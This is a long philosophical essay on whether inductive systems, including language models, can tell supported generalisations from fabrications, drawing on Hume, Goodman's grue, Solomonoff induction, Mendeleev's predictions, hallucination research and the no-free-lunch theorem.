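# Can a system that learns from data tell justified generalisation from fabrication?

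## What it means for a claim to go beyond its data

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. A doctor reasons inductively when she expects a drug to help the next patient because it helped earlier ones, and so does a computer program that labels a new photograph after learning from labelled ones. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, contrast this with deduction, which derives what follows logically from given premises. Inductive conclusions never have the certainty of deductive ones, because the observations behind them are almost always incomplete. Any person, method or machine that draws such conclusions is an inductive system, and everything it concludes about a new case goes beyond its data. Some conclusions have good grounds in the data and others are made up. Whether anyone can tell the two apart is a question for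 philosophy, statistics and computer science.

For example, a student hangs weights from a spring, records how far it stretches, and loses one of the readings.

| Load (grams) | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stretch (cm) | 2.0 | 4.0 | ? | 8.0 | 10.0 |

One classmate notices that every extra 100 grams stretches the spring another 2 cm, and writes 6.0 in the gap. Another writes 6.3 because it looks like a typical spring reading. Real readings scatter a little, so neither figure would surprise a teacher reading the finished table.

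The entries 6.0 and 6.3 differ in how they relate to the other four readings. A claim has support when the data, together with stated assumptions, favour it over its rivals. The entry 6.0 is a justified generalisation, which is a supported claim about an unobserved case. The entry 6.3 is a fabrication, which is a specific claim that is presented as known but lacks support.

### Truth and support

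Suppose the lost reading is found and it was 6.3, because the weight stamped 300 grams really weighed 315. The invented entry was then true and the calculated one false, but the invented entry is still no better supported. Truth depends on how the world is, and support depends on the data and assumptions, so a claim can be true and supported, true and unsupported, false and supported, or false and unsupported.

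| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | A commuter whose bus has come at 8:10 every weekday for a year says that it will come at 8:10 tomorrow. It does. | The commuter says the same the next evening. The driver falls ill and no bus comes. |
| **Unsupported** | A visitor who has never seen the timetable assures a stranger that the bus comes at 8:10. It does. | The visitor assures another stranger that the last bus leaves at 11:40. It leaves at 10:55. |

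The visitor fabricated twice and the commuter never did, but each made one error, so an observer who counted only errors would rate them equally trustworthy.

Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, measured how large this discrepancy can be. They checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 news summaries generated by BART, a text-generating program, first against the original article and then against outside sources. Of these items, 441 (15.5 per cent) did not follow from the article but were true. Another 421 (14.8 per cent) did not follow from it and were either false or impossible to confirm. Counting only errors would therefore have missed about half of the material the program added.

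One of the true additions shows that support is always relative to some body of data, so anyone who calls a claim unsupported has to say which data they mean. An article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART's summary called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The article didn't support the title or the first name, but BART's training text may well have. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) describes a similar case, in which a program correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016 although its source gave no year. The paper attributes such additions to knowledge picked up in training.

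### Hume's argument

All this assumes that data can favour one claim about an unobserved case over another. The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1739, and more briefly in 1748, that no reasoning establishes this assumption. In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, he gives the example of bread. The bread he ate in the past nourished him, and he asks what entitles him to expect the same of another loaf that looks just like it. Henderson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *The Problem of Induction*, reconstructs the argument from eight premises, which are roughly as follows.

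1. There are only two kinds of argument. Demonstrative arguments use reasoning alone, as geometry does, and probable arguments draw on experience.
2. The step from past loaves to the next one presupposes that unobserved cases resemble observed ones. Henderson calls this the Uniformity Principle.
3. A demonstrative argument establishes only what nobody can deny without contradiction.
4. Anyone can deny the Uniformity Principle without contradiction. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow, but tastes of salt or feels like fire. So no demonstrative argument establishes the principle.
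5. Any probable argument for the principle presupposes it. Nature has been uniform so far, but that record bears on tomorrow only if tomorrow resembles the past.
6. An argument may not presuppose the very thing it is meant to establish. So no probable argument supports the principle either, and no third kind of argument is left.
7. Without an argument for the principle, no chain of reasoning leads from past loaves to the next one.
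8. An inference without such a chain of reasoning lacks justification. So the expectation about the next loaf lacks justification.

Hume thought that custom, a natural habit of mind, leads people to expect new cases to resemble past ones, and that only "a fool or madman" would dispute the authority of experience. Henderson notes that some commentators read him as explaining where inductive beliefs come from without condemning them.

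Later philosophers have challenged almost every step of Hume's argument. Immanuel Kant held that reasoning alone can establish some substantial truths about the world, including truths about causation. David Armstrong, Laurence BonJour and John Foster argued that it is enough to show that an inductive conclusion is probable, and that we can infer this from its being part of the best explanation of the evidence. A follower of Hume will ask what justifies that rule, since it too goes beyond the observations. Reliabilists deny that justification requires a chain of reasoning, and hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually yields true beliefs. Peter Strawson, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, thought the whole problem rested on a conceptual misunderstanding. Nelson Goodman added a further difficulty with his puzzle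 about "grue" emeralds, which shows that past cases can be extended in rival ways that all count as uniform. No reply has won general agreement, and many philosophers accept that the problem has no solution.

If the argument succeeds without limit, the entry 6.0 in the spring table is no more justified than 6.3, and the commuter is no more justified than the visitor. Bertrand Russell wrote that if nobody can answer Hume, "there is no intellectual difference between sanity and insanity". Someone who fully accepts the sceptical conclusion can still call a claim false, but can't call it a fabrication as opposed to a reasonable inference.

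One modest way to keep the distinction is to state one's assumptions openly. If a spring stretches in proportion to its load, then the four surviving readings favour 6.0 over 6.3. Hume's argument concerns whether anyone is justified in assuming this proportionality. It doesn't affect the conditional statement, which is arithmetic. Every verdict of "supported" therefore depends on assumptions, and the no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning express this dependence mathematically.

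### How a machine fills the gap

Fitting a model to data means doing by calculation what the first classmate did by eye. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. For the spring, the formula might be *stretch = k × load*. A computer starts with some value of *k*, adds up the squared differences between the formula's outputs and the recorded readings, and adjusts *k* to reduce the total. At *k* = 0.02 cm per gram, the differences are zero, and the fitted formula gives 6.0 cm for a load of 300 grams.

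Other formulas fit just as well. Write *m* for the load in grams and take

*stretch = 0.02m + c(m − 100)(m − 200)(m − 400)(m − 500).*

At each of the four recorded loads, one of the brackets is zero, so the extra term vanishes and the formula matches the data exactly for any value of *c*. Setting *c* to 7.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ makes the formula give exactly 6.3 at 300 grams. Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, similarly draws two curves through one set of dots to illustrate that a learner with only the dots cannot determine which curve will do better on new cases.

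The choice between them depends on a prior, meaning what one assumes about the likely answers before seeing the data. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis. Both formulas match the readings perfectly, so if the straight line began 99 times as probable as its rival, it ends 99 times as probable. The data rule out every straight line with a different slope, but the preference for 6.0 over 6.3 comes from the prior. Rathmanner and Hutter compare the prior's role in induction to that of the axioms assumed in a deduction.

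A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a very large fitted model. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a computer adjusts the model's parameters so that it assigns higher probability to the word that comes next in a vast body of text. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be parts of words.) To produce an answer, software picks a next word according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Later training adjusts the model further, often to make its answers more helpful or accurate. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the result as a massive collection of probabilistic laws that link stretches of text to their continuations, and counts both the training and the use of such models as induction.

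This procedure produces a continuation for any question, whether or not the training text contained an answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

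Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 70 per cent. Calibration is measured over many statements, so it does not show which of them had grounds. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system that got every question wrong while stating zero confidence each time would have no calibration error.

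Abstention means answering "I don't know" instead of making a specific claim. Whether abstaining is better than answering depends on the scoring. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *L* points and an abstention earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right has an expected score of *p − L(1 − p)*, so answering is better only if *p* exceeds *L/(1 + L)*. That threshold is 50 per cent when *L* is 1 and 75 per cent when *L* is 3. Most of the influential tests of language models set *L* at zero, so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

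The same researchers' results on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, show how this affects error counts. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent of the questions correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini, also from OpenAI, answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly and abstained on the rest, which makes it look far less prone to making things up. But when the instructions said that only correct answers would earn credit and invited a best guess, its wrong answers rose to 76.7 per cent, although it had not lost any knowledge between the two runs. The extra errors were not fabrications in the strict sense, because a guess given on request is not presented as known.

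### Two meanings of "hallucination"

Researchers usually call these failures in language models hallucination, and they use the word in two main ways. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to mean plausible falsehoods. They also mention a common alternative definition, which is output not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) adopt a definition of this second kind in *HalluLens* and insist on distinguishing hallucination from factual error. The earlier *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separated faithfulness to a source from agreement with world knowledge, and warned that the criteria vary from task to task.

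The two usages of "hallucination" classify some answers differently, as Bang and colleagues illustrate with the Olympics. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo. By the end of 2024 that answer was false, since Paris had hosted the Games, but it agreed with everything in the training data. It is therefore a hallucination if the word means falsehood, but not if it means lack of grounding. The reverse can happen when a model is given a document that places the 2024 Games in Cape Town and is asked where they took place according to the document. The answer "Paris" is true of the world but contradicts the source, so it counts as a hallucination only under the second meaning.

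Neither usage quite captures fabrication. Defining hallucination as falsehood includes the commuter's reasonable mistake and excludes the visitor's lucky guess. Defining it as lack of grounding comes closer, but leaves grounding undefined. Xu gives the example 14159 + 26535 = 40694, which need not appear in any training set. If only claims that appear in the data are grounded, a model that correctly works out this sum without having seen it has hallucinated. If grounded claims include whatever the data support, nobody can apply the definition without an account of what counts as support.

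Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve "hallucination" for wrong answers given without any expression of doubt. They audited papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Published hallucination rates may therefore measure quite different things.

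### Three questions

Definitions aside, researchers disagree about whether machines can avoid the problem. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, the company's summary of its research, states that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. Xu replies that a system which abstained on everything outside its records would be useless. Told that 1 + 1 = 2 and that *x* × 2 = *x* + *x*, it ought to be able to work out 1 × 2. Both points are sound, and they leave the real dispute open. Abstention helps only if the system abstains on the claims that lack support and answers the others, which requires some way to tell them apart. For any inductive system, then, there are three things to ask:

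1. Is there a difference, given stated assumptions, between the claims that the data support and those that the system has made up?
2. Can the system itself detect the difference?
3. Can an outside checker detect it?

The answers can differ. In the spring example, the difference exists if we assume that stretch is proportional to load. The second classmate can detect it because she remembers inventing her number, though she may not be able to a month later with only the finished table in front of her. Xu objects that a second program trained to spot hallucinations must also generalise from examples, which only moves the problem from the generator to the detector. This is true of detectors that learn, though an imperfect one may still catch many errors. The objection does not apply to a teacher who repeats the measurement or recalculates the missing entry from the other four readings. Recalculating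 tests whether the entry has support, while measuring again tests whether it is true. If the weight on the hook is mislabelled, the teacher who measures will pass the invented number and fail the calculated one.

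## Green emeralds and missing elements: why some patterns support predictions

The curve that gave 6.3 for the missing spring reading fitted the other four readings, but its formula looked contrived. Most people would reject such a formula, but in the 1940s and 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed how hard it is to say what justifies rejecting it. Hume had already asked why we should expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones at all. Observed cases resemble one another in many respects, which lead to different predictions, so Goodman asked which of these resemblances we should expect unobserved cases to share.

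### Grue

Goodman's example uses an invented word, "grue". Pick a future moment *t*, say the start of 2040. The philosopher of science John Norton (2006), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What Is New*, sets out the definition in two parts:

- A thing that someone examines before *t* is grue just in case it is green.
- Any other thing is grue just in case it is blue.

A companion word, "bleen", has the same definition with the colours swapped. Nothing has to change colour for either word to apply. An emerald that a miner first digs up in 2041 is grue if it is blue, and it was blue underground all along. (Jewellers reserve the name "emerald" for green beryl and call blue beryl aquamarine, so strictly the puzzle needs a name for the gem that leaves its colour open.)

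Every emerald examined so far is green. Since they were all examined before 2040, they are all also grue.

| Hypothesis | Emeralds examined before 2040 | All other emeralds |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | green | green |
| All emeralds are grue | green | blue |

A thousand more green emeralds this year would fit both hypotheses equally well, so they would leave the odds between them unchanged, as with the two spring formulas. Fit with the data therefore can't separate the good generalisation from the bad one. Enumerative induction is the rule that finding some As to be B supports the claim that all As are B. Norton points out that if B may be any predicate (any word for a property), this rule lets us infer from a long record of green emeralds that the emeralds of 2041 will be blue.

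Goodman also gave examples without invented words. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that supports the claim that the next piece will, but if one man in a lecture room is a third son, that gives no reason to think the man beside him is one too. Goodman called predicates that carry over to new cases "projectible". His new riddle of induction is the problem of saying which predicates are projectible.

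### Why calling grue artificial fails

Goodman argued that we cannot reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" does not. He imagined people who grow up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words. They would define "green" as applying to things examined before *t* if they are grue, and to other things if they are bleen, so for them "green" is the word with a date in its definition. The two sets of definitions are the same sentences with the words exchanged, so any rule that considers only the form of a definition will reject whichever pair of words its user learned second. Norton adds that appealing to sameness does not help either. We say that a green emerald examined in 2030 and a green one examined in 2041 have the same colour, but a speaker of the other language can define "same" so that it applies to two grue ones.

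Richard Swinburne looked for the difference between "green" and "grue" in how people apply the words. Someone who has lost track of the date can tell by looking that a stone is green, but not whether it is grue. This asymmetry makes "green" the more convenient word, but it doesn't show that the next emerald will be green unless the properties we can recognise without knowing the date are also the ones that persist. That is a further claim about unobserved cases.

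*Counterfactuals and Grue* describes another popular strategy, which is to consider what would have happened otherwise. The paper uses a variant of "grue" that means green and observed, or blue and unobserved. An emerald on a jeweller's table would still have been green if nobody had ever observed it, but it would not have been grue. Greenness seems to belong to the stone, whereas being grue depends on whether somebody has looked. Most people find this persuasive, but they believe the emerald would still have been green because they think that looking at a gem has no effect on its colour. Nobody has compared observed gems with unobserved ones, so this belief too goes beyond the data.

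### Entrenchment and natural kinds

Goodman's solution was entrenchment. A predicate is well entrenched if people have often used it, or another word for the same things, in actual predictions. When two conflicting generalisations fit the evidence equally well, Goodman's rule favours the one with the better entrenched predicate. "Green" has a long record of use in predictions and "grue" has none, so we should expect green emeralds.

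The rule gives a definite answer here, but the answer depends on the history of a language. A community that had always made its predictions with "grue" could follow the same rule and expect blue emeralds in 2041. Goodman could accept this, because he thought that rules of inference are justified by the inferences people accept in practice, and that neither has a deeper justification. His rule is plausible as a description of human habits, but someone who wants to know whether a claim has support mostly learns from it what people are used to. The rule is also hard to apply to new scientific terms, which have no record of past use and must rely on the records of older, related terms.

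Willard Van Orman Quine proposed to restrict induction to natural kinds, groups whose members really are alike. Green things form such a group, but grue things don't. He struggled to define a natural kind. One definition he considered was a set whose members resemble one another more than any outsider resembles all of them. Goodman had already pointed out that a jumble of red round things, red wooden things and round wooden things would pass that test.

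Quine also suggested that natural selection helps explain why human judgements of similarity work as well as they do. If our sense of which things are alike is partly inherited, selection would have favoured ancestors whose groupings led to successful predictions. That may explain why people find "green" natural, but it can't justify preferring "green" to "grue". This selection happened before 2040, and until then an animal that expects grue leaves does exactly as well as one that expects green leaves.

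### Norton's background facts

Norton doubts that any general rule will settle such cases. In his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject justify inferences about it. Marie Curie prepared about a tenth of a gram of radium chloride, examined its crystals and inferred that all radium chloride would crystallise in the same way. Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, argues that what nineteenth-century scientists had discovered about crystalline substances justified her inference. Her sample was also in Paris and at room temperature, but nothing chemists knew justified inferring that all radium chloride was too.

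Green emeralds support predictions about the colour of other emeralds because gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, whereas they show no such regularity in being grue. Emeralds are green because traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal absorb light of other colours, so a blue stone would need different impurities or a change in how chromium absorbs light.

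All the evidence for this fact about gems comes from gems found before 2040, so a grue version of the fact fits the evidence equally well. Norton accepts that justifying the fact leads to further inductions in gemmology and chemistry, but he denies that a defender of grue can succeed by rewriting those too. If she rewrote all of science in the same way, every prism, colour swatch and light detector would shift at *t* along with the emeralds. No observation could then distinguish the two sciences, and Norton concludes that they are the same science expressed in different vocabularies.

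Norton compares the case to a universe that doubles in size overnight while its clocks slow to half speed and its masses halve. If we leave gravity aside, every law of physics keeps its form and its constants. An emerald that reflected light at 550 terahertz before the change now reflects it at 275, but an instrument still reads 550 because its clock has slowed too. Norton sees no reason to call this a different world.

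His argument works against a complete rewriting, but not against a more modest rival hypothesis, which says that the emeralds of 2041 really will be blue as measured by ordinary, unchanged instruments. Norton would appeal to existing chemistry, but a defender of the rival could propose a chemistry that agrees with ours until 2040 and then departs from it. Norton argues that two competing sciences can't coexist for long, because new evidence that strengthens one weakens the other. But these two chemistries agree about every observation before 2040, so until then no evidence can favour one over the other.

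So the material theory gives a usable standard, though it does not defeat every rival. Given the chemistry we accept, "all green" has support and "all grue" has none, and a critic who disagrees must say which part of chemistry she rejects. Norton also explains how an inquiry can start before the necessary facts are known. A scientist may adopt a background fact as a hypothesis, taking on what Norton calls an inductive debt. If she never finds independent support for the hypothesis, we must judge the original inference unwarranted. He holds that only a true proposition can serve as a warrant, so a careful person who relies on a false one has no warrant and may be unable to discover this at the time.

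### Simplicity and program length

Many people feel that "all emeralds are green" is the simpler hypothesis. A Bayesian can express this by giving "all grue" a very low prior probability. Norton notes that green emeralds will then raise the probability of both hypotheses, but "all grue" will stay improbable. Only the low prior makes "all grue" less probable than "all green", so it needs a justification. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff published a general method for setting priors. Rathmanner and Hutter present it as a combination of Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and William of Ockham's advice to prefer the simplest.

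Solomonoff treated each hypothesis as a computer program that prints out a sequence of observations. Choose a programming language in which one can write any possible program, with each program coded as a string of bits (zeros and ones) so that no complete program is the beginning of another. A program *p* that is *ℓ(p)* bits long gets the weight

*2^(−ℓ(p)),*

which is the chance of producing it by tossing a coin for each bit. The prior probability of a series of observations *x* is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with *x*:

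*M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).*

To predict the next observation, the method discards every program whose output doesn't match the observations so far, then compares the total weight of the remaining programs that produce each possible continuation. If *M(x)* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with *x*, the probability that the next item after *x* is *a* is *M(xa)/M(x)*.

For emeralds, one program prints "green" for ever. Another prints "green" up to a certain point and "blue" afterwards, so it must contain the switching point and an instruction to switch. If these take 30 extra bits, the second program's weight is 2³⁰ (about a billion) times smaller. Both programs match all the data before the switch, so the ratio is still about a billion to one after a million green emeralds.

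But a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design an equally powerful language in which a very short command prints "green" until 2040 and "blue" afterwards, while printing "green" for ever takes extra instructions. Solomonoff's weights would then favour the prediction that emeralds will be blue after 2040. Goodman's point about "grue" and "bleen" therefore applies to programming languages too.

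The standard reply is a theorem that limits how much the choice of language matters. If a translator from language B into language A takes *c* bits, then every program in B has an equivalent in A that is at most *c* bits longer. The choice of language can therefore reduce the weight of a hypothesis by a factor of at most 2^*c*, and *c* does not depend on the data. If two hypotheses keep making different predictions, enough data will outweigh this fixed handicap. Solomonoff also proved that, for any process a computer program can describe, his method's total expected squared error is finite over an endless series of predictions. Someone who chose a bad language would make mistakes in 2040 but recover as more data came in.

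That is a guarantee about the long run, but Goodman's question concerns the first emerald of 2040. Before then no observation favours either hypothesis over the other, so the handicap from a bad language does not shrink. Requiring the language to be simple raises the same problem again, because we would need a way to measure its simplicity. Solomonoff's work makes the preference for simplicity exact only once someone has chosen a language, so Rathmanner and Hutter claim too much when they suggest that it arguably solves the problem of formalising optimal induction. Working methods also only approximate the weights, because calculating them exactly would require knowing in advance what every possible program will eventually print, which no program can do.

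### Mendeleev's gaps

Scientists do find patterns that hold for new cases. In 1869 the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev arranged the 63 known elements by atomic weight (roughly, how heavy an atom is compared with one of hydrogen) and found that similar chemical properties recurred at intervals. He had to leave gaps to keep similar elements in the same column. In 1871 he described in detail three elements that he expected to fill them, including eka-silicon, the missing element below silicon.

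Its neighbours in his table were silicon above (atomic weight 28), tin below (118), arsenic on the right (75) and another missing element on the left, for which he predicted 68. These weights average 72.25, and Mendeleev predicted 72. In 1886 the German chemist Clemens Winkler isolated a new element from a silver ore and called it germanium. He first thought it belonged in a different gap, between antimony and bismuth, but its measured properties showed that it belonged in the one below silicon.

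| Property | Eka-silicon, predicted in 1871 | Germanium, as first measured |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic weight | 72 | 72.3 |
| Density (g/cm³) | 5.5 | 5.47 |
| Density of its oxide (g/cm³) | 4.7 | 4.70 |
| Boiling point of its chloride | somewhat below 100 °C | 86 °C |
| Density of its chloride (g/cm³) | 1.9 | 1.89 |
| Boiling point of its ethyl compound | 160 °C | 160 °C |

Modern measurements give an atomic weight of 72.63 and a density of 5.32, so part of the agreement on density was luck. Even so, someone guessing without a pattern would be very unlikely to come this close on six properties at once.

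By then gallium, discovered in 1875, and scandium, discovered in 1879, had filled two of his other gaps. Gallium's discoverer, Paul-Émile Lecoq de Boisbaudran, first measured its density as 4.7. Mendeleev had predicted about 5.9 and suggested that the sample was impure. Lecoq de Boisbaudran purified it, measured again and got 5.9. On Norton's account, Mendeleev had provisionally assumed that the periodic pattern covers undiscovered elements, and these discoveries provided much of the evidence this assumption needed before Winkler began his work.

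### Elements that do not exist

Many of Mendeleev's other predictions failed. He left the entire ninth row of his 1871 table blank for elements he expected to continue the pattern of columns. Most elements in that range of atomic weights turned out to be lanthanides, a series of metals so alike that they don't spread across the columns.

Two of Mendeleev's later predictions failed completely. During the solar eclipse of 1869, Charles Young and William Harkness each saw a green line in the light of the Sun's outer atmosphere, the corona. The line matched no known element, so astronomers attributed it to a new one, coronium. In *An Attempt Towards a Chemical Conception of the Ether*, which appeared in English in 1904, Mendeleev placed coronium above helium and gave it an atomic weight of about 0.4. He put a still lighter element above coronium, which he thought made up the ether, the medium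 in which most physicists then thought light travelled. He argued from the pattern of weights in his table that this element's atomic weight was at most 0.17. He also wanted its atoms to move fast enough to escape the gravity of stars, which brought the figure down to about a millionth of the weight of hydrogen.

Neither element exists. Around 1940 Walter Grotrian and Bengt Edlén traced the green line to iron atoms that had lost 13 of their 26 electrons in the extreme heat of the corona. Physicists had given up the ether some decades earlier. Henry Moseley's 1913 X-ray measurements showed that each element has a whole-number place in the series, now known to be the number of protons in its nucleus. Germanium has 32, between gallium with 31 and arsenic with 33. Hydrogen has one, so there is no place before it.

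Even without knowing about protons, a chemist of Mendeleev's day could have seen that these predictions rested on very different grounds. They could have tested the method of averaging four neighbours on known elements. With the weights in the 1871 table, it gives 78 for selenium, matching the table, and 87.5 for strontium, which the table lists as 87. For phosphorus, much nearer the top of the table, it gives 37, but the true weight is 31. So the method worked well in the middle of the table, where eka-silicon belonged, but was already inaccurate well below the place where Mendeleev later put the ether.

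The ether element didn't even have neighbours on all sides. From xenon up to helium, the atomic weights of the noble gases fall by successive factors of about 1.6, 2.1, 2.0 and 5.0, which don't determine the next factor. Mendeleev estimated the ether element's weight in two ways, getting at most 0.17 by one and a millionth by the other, which shows how little the pattern constrained the answer. He called the work an attempt in its title, so he wasn't presenting a guess as knowledge, but the figures still lacked support.

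Coronium is a harder case, because the same kind of inference worked for helium. In 1868 astronomers saw an unexplained yellow line in sunlight, and Norman Lockyer attributed it to a new element, which William Ramsay found on Earth in 1895. In the 1870s the case for coronium looked much like the case for helium, since each rested on a bright line that matched nothing in the laboratory. Both inferences assumed that no known element could produce the line under unfamiliar conditions. That assumption was correct for the yellow line but not for the green one, which came from iron atoms that had lost half their electrons. Nobody could have suspected this before the electron was discovered. Given what astronomers then assumed, the claim that coronium existed had some support, even though it turned out to be false, but the atomic weight of 0.4 proposed for it had very little.

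Most replies to Goodman fail to separate Mendeleev's good predictions from his bad ones. Entrenchment doesn't separate them, because "element" and "atomic weight" were equally entrenched in both. An appeal to natural kinds doesn't either, because chemical elements are the textbook example and Mendeleev took coronium and the ether to be elements. A preference for simplicity would have favoured extending the regular columns through the ninth row, where they broke down. Norton's approach does better, because it directs attention to where in the table a pattern holds and what else is known there. But it could not have shown in 1870 that the coronium prediction was wrong, because the false assumption behind that prediction then looked exactly like a true one.

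### Language models and varied evidence

Chemists can test a pattern on known elements because they know what an element is and which properties matter. A language model starts with only text and must learn which words in a sentence are relevant to the next one. Pietsch argues in *Nothing New Under the Sun* that such models do this by a method he calls variational induction, which philosophers have described since the Middle Ages. Enumerative induction relies on how often a pattern has held, whereas variational induction relies on what happens when circumstances change.

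Its main tool is the method of difference. Someone who wants to learn which wall switch controls a ceiling light can flip one switch and leave the others alone. The switch is relevant if the light changes and irrelevant if it doesn't, provided that nothing else important changed at the same time. Pietsch calls this proviso the homogeneity condition.

Training a language model involves no such deliberate experiments. Pietsch argues that reducing the model's errors in predicting the next word has the same effect when the texts are varied enough. He gives four training sentences, each ending with the translation of an English noun. Two end with "Hund", the German for "dog", and differ only in that one calls "dog" a word and the other calls it a token. Another ends with "chien", the French for "dog", and the last ends with "Katze", the German for "cat".

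A model will get at least one last word wrong if it ignores the difference between "German" and "French" or between "dog" and "cat", or if it treats the change from "word" to "token" as important. Only a model that has sorted the relevant words from the irrelevant ones gets all four right, so reducing the error pushes the parameters towards that sorting. Pietsch finds support for this in how developers prepare their data. OpenAI's researchers wanted as large and diverse a collection of text as possible for GPT-2, an early language model, and developers routinely delete repeated sentences, which would make little sense if repetition were what counted.

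The argument is convincing for spurious patterns that the training text can expose, but weaker where circumstances never vary independently. Pietsch's own example is a training set with only two sentences. In one, the English word "dog" becomes the German "Hund", and in the other, the English token "cat" becomes the French "chat". The noun, the target language and the label ("word" or "token") all change at once, so the data can't show which of them matters. Galli (2023) argues that variational induction faces a general problem of this kind when it is used to infer causes from observational data. In *Big Data and Causation*, Pietsch replies that the ambiguity does not affect relationships that people can use to manipulate an outcome.

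Goodman's puzzle is an extreme case of the same difficulty. Every emerald examined so far was examined before 2040, so the circumstance "before 2040 or not" has never varied and the method of difference has nothing to compare. A follower of Pietsch can reply that dates have varied a great deal and that emeralds were green on all of them, but this is evidence that dates are irrelevant only if we describe the circumstance as "the date". To answer Goodman, then, variational induction needs an assumption about which descriptions of the circumstances to use, or about which circumstances may matter at all. Pietsch says that people usually have robust intuitions about what is potentially relevant, and Goodman, Quine and Norton each try to explain where those intuitions come from.

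A language model has no such intuitions, but its design also favours some patterns over others. Pietsch notes that a network's inner layers can be narrower than the layers before them, which forces the network to compress what it has learned and so to use simpler patterns. Which patterns count as simple depends on the network's architecture, much as a program's length depends on the programming language.

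Pietsch attributes hallucination, meaning invented content, to too little data on a topic, and adds that we can tell only in hindsight whether there was enough. If a model had learned only from the two ambiguous sentences and a user asked it to complete "the English word 'dog' translates to the French", it would still produce some word. It could have learned to answer "Hund" or "chat" without making any errors on its training data.

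## Eight bowls of oats: what data show only with assumptions

More than one rule fits the two training sentences about "dog" and "cat", and nobody can list all the rules that fit a large body of text. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) uses an example with few enough rules to count.

A woman eats oatmeal every morning and wants to predict whether it will taste good. Before eating, she can check whether the bowl is hot, whether its colour is bright and whether it is free of any bad smell. She records the three answers in that order, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, so 110 is a hot, bright bowl that smells bad. There are eight kinds of bowl, and we assume each kind always tastes the same. She has tried 000, 001, 010, 100, 011 and 101, and all six tasted bad. She has not tried 110 or 111, the two kinds that are both hot and bright.

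A labelling marks each of the eight kinds as tasting good or bad. Of the 2⁸ = 256 possible labellings, only four fit her six breakfasts. The table shows what fraction of the two untasted bowls each of three learners would get wrong under each of these four.

| True taste of 110 and 111 | Learner predicts bad, bad | Learner predicts tasty, tasty | Learner predicts bad, tasty |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad, bad | 0 | 1 | ½ |
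| bad, tasty | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| tasty, bad | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| tasty, tasty | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **Average** | **½** | **½** | **½** |

The fourth possible learner, which predicts tasty for 110 and bad for 111, also averages one half. A coin would do as well.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published general versions of this result in the 1990s. Let *U* be the uniform distribution over labellings, which gives each of the 256 the same probability. Let *A* be any learner and *S* any set of tasted bowls that leaves out at least one kind. Write *L(A, S, f)* for the fraction of untasted kinds that *A* gets wrong when *f* is the true labelling. Then the average of *L* over all labellings is

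*E_(f∼U)[L(A, S, f)] = 1/2.*

The proof is that a given untasted kind is tasty in exactly half of the labellings that agree with the tastings and bad in the other half. Any prediction the learner makes for that kind is therefore wrong in half of them. The same holds for every other untasted kind, however the tastings turn out.

The uniform weighting in effect assumes that a fair coin toss settled the taste of each kind of bowl, though it may look neutral. With 20 features there would be 1,048,576 kinds. A person who had tasted all but one and found them all bad would still have to give even odds on the last. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described this as a universe in which learning is impossible. George Boole had made a similar point in 1854 about a bag in which each ball is equally likely to be black or white. So the theorem shows how learners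 do on average if experience doesn't help them predict new cases, and a different prior would give a different average.

### Two assumptions about taste

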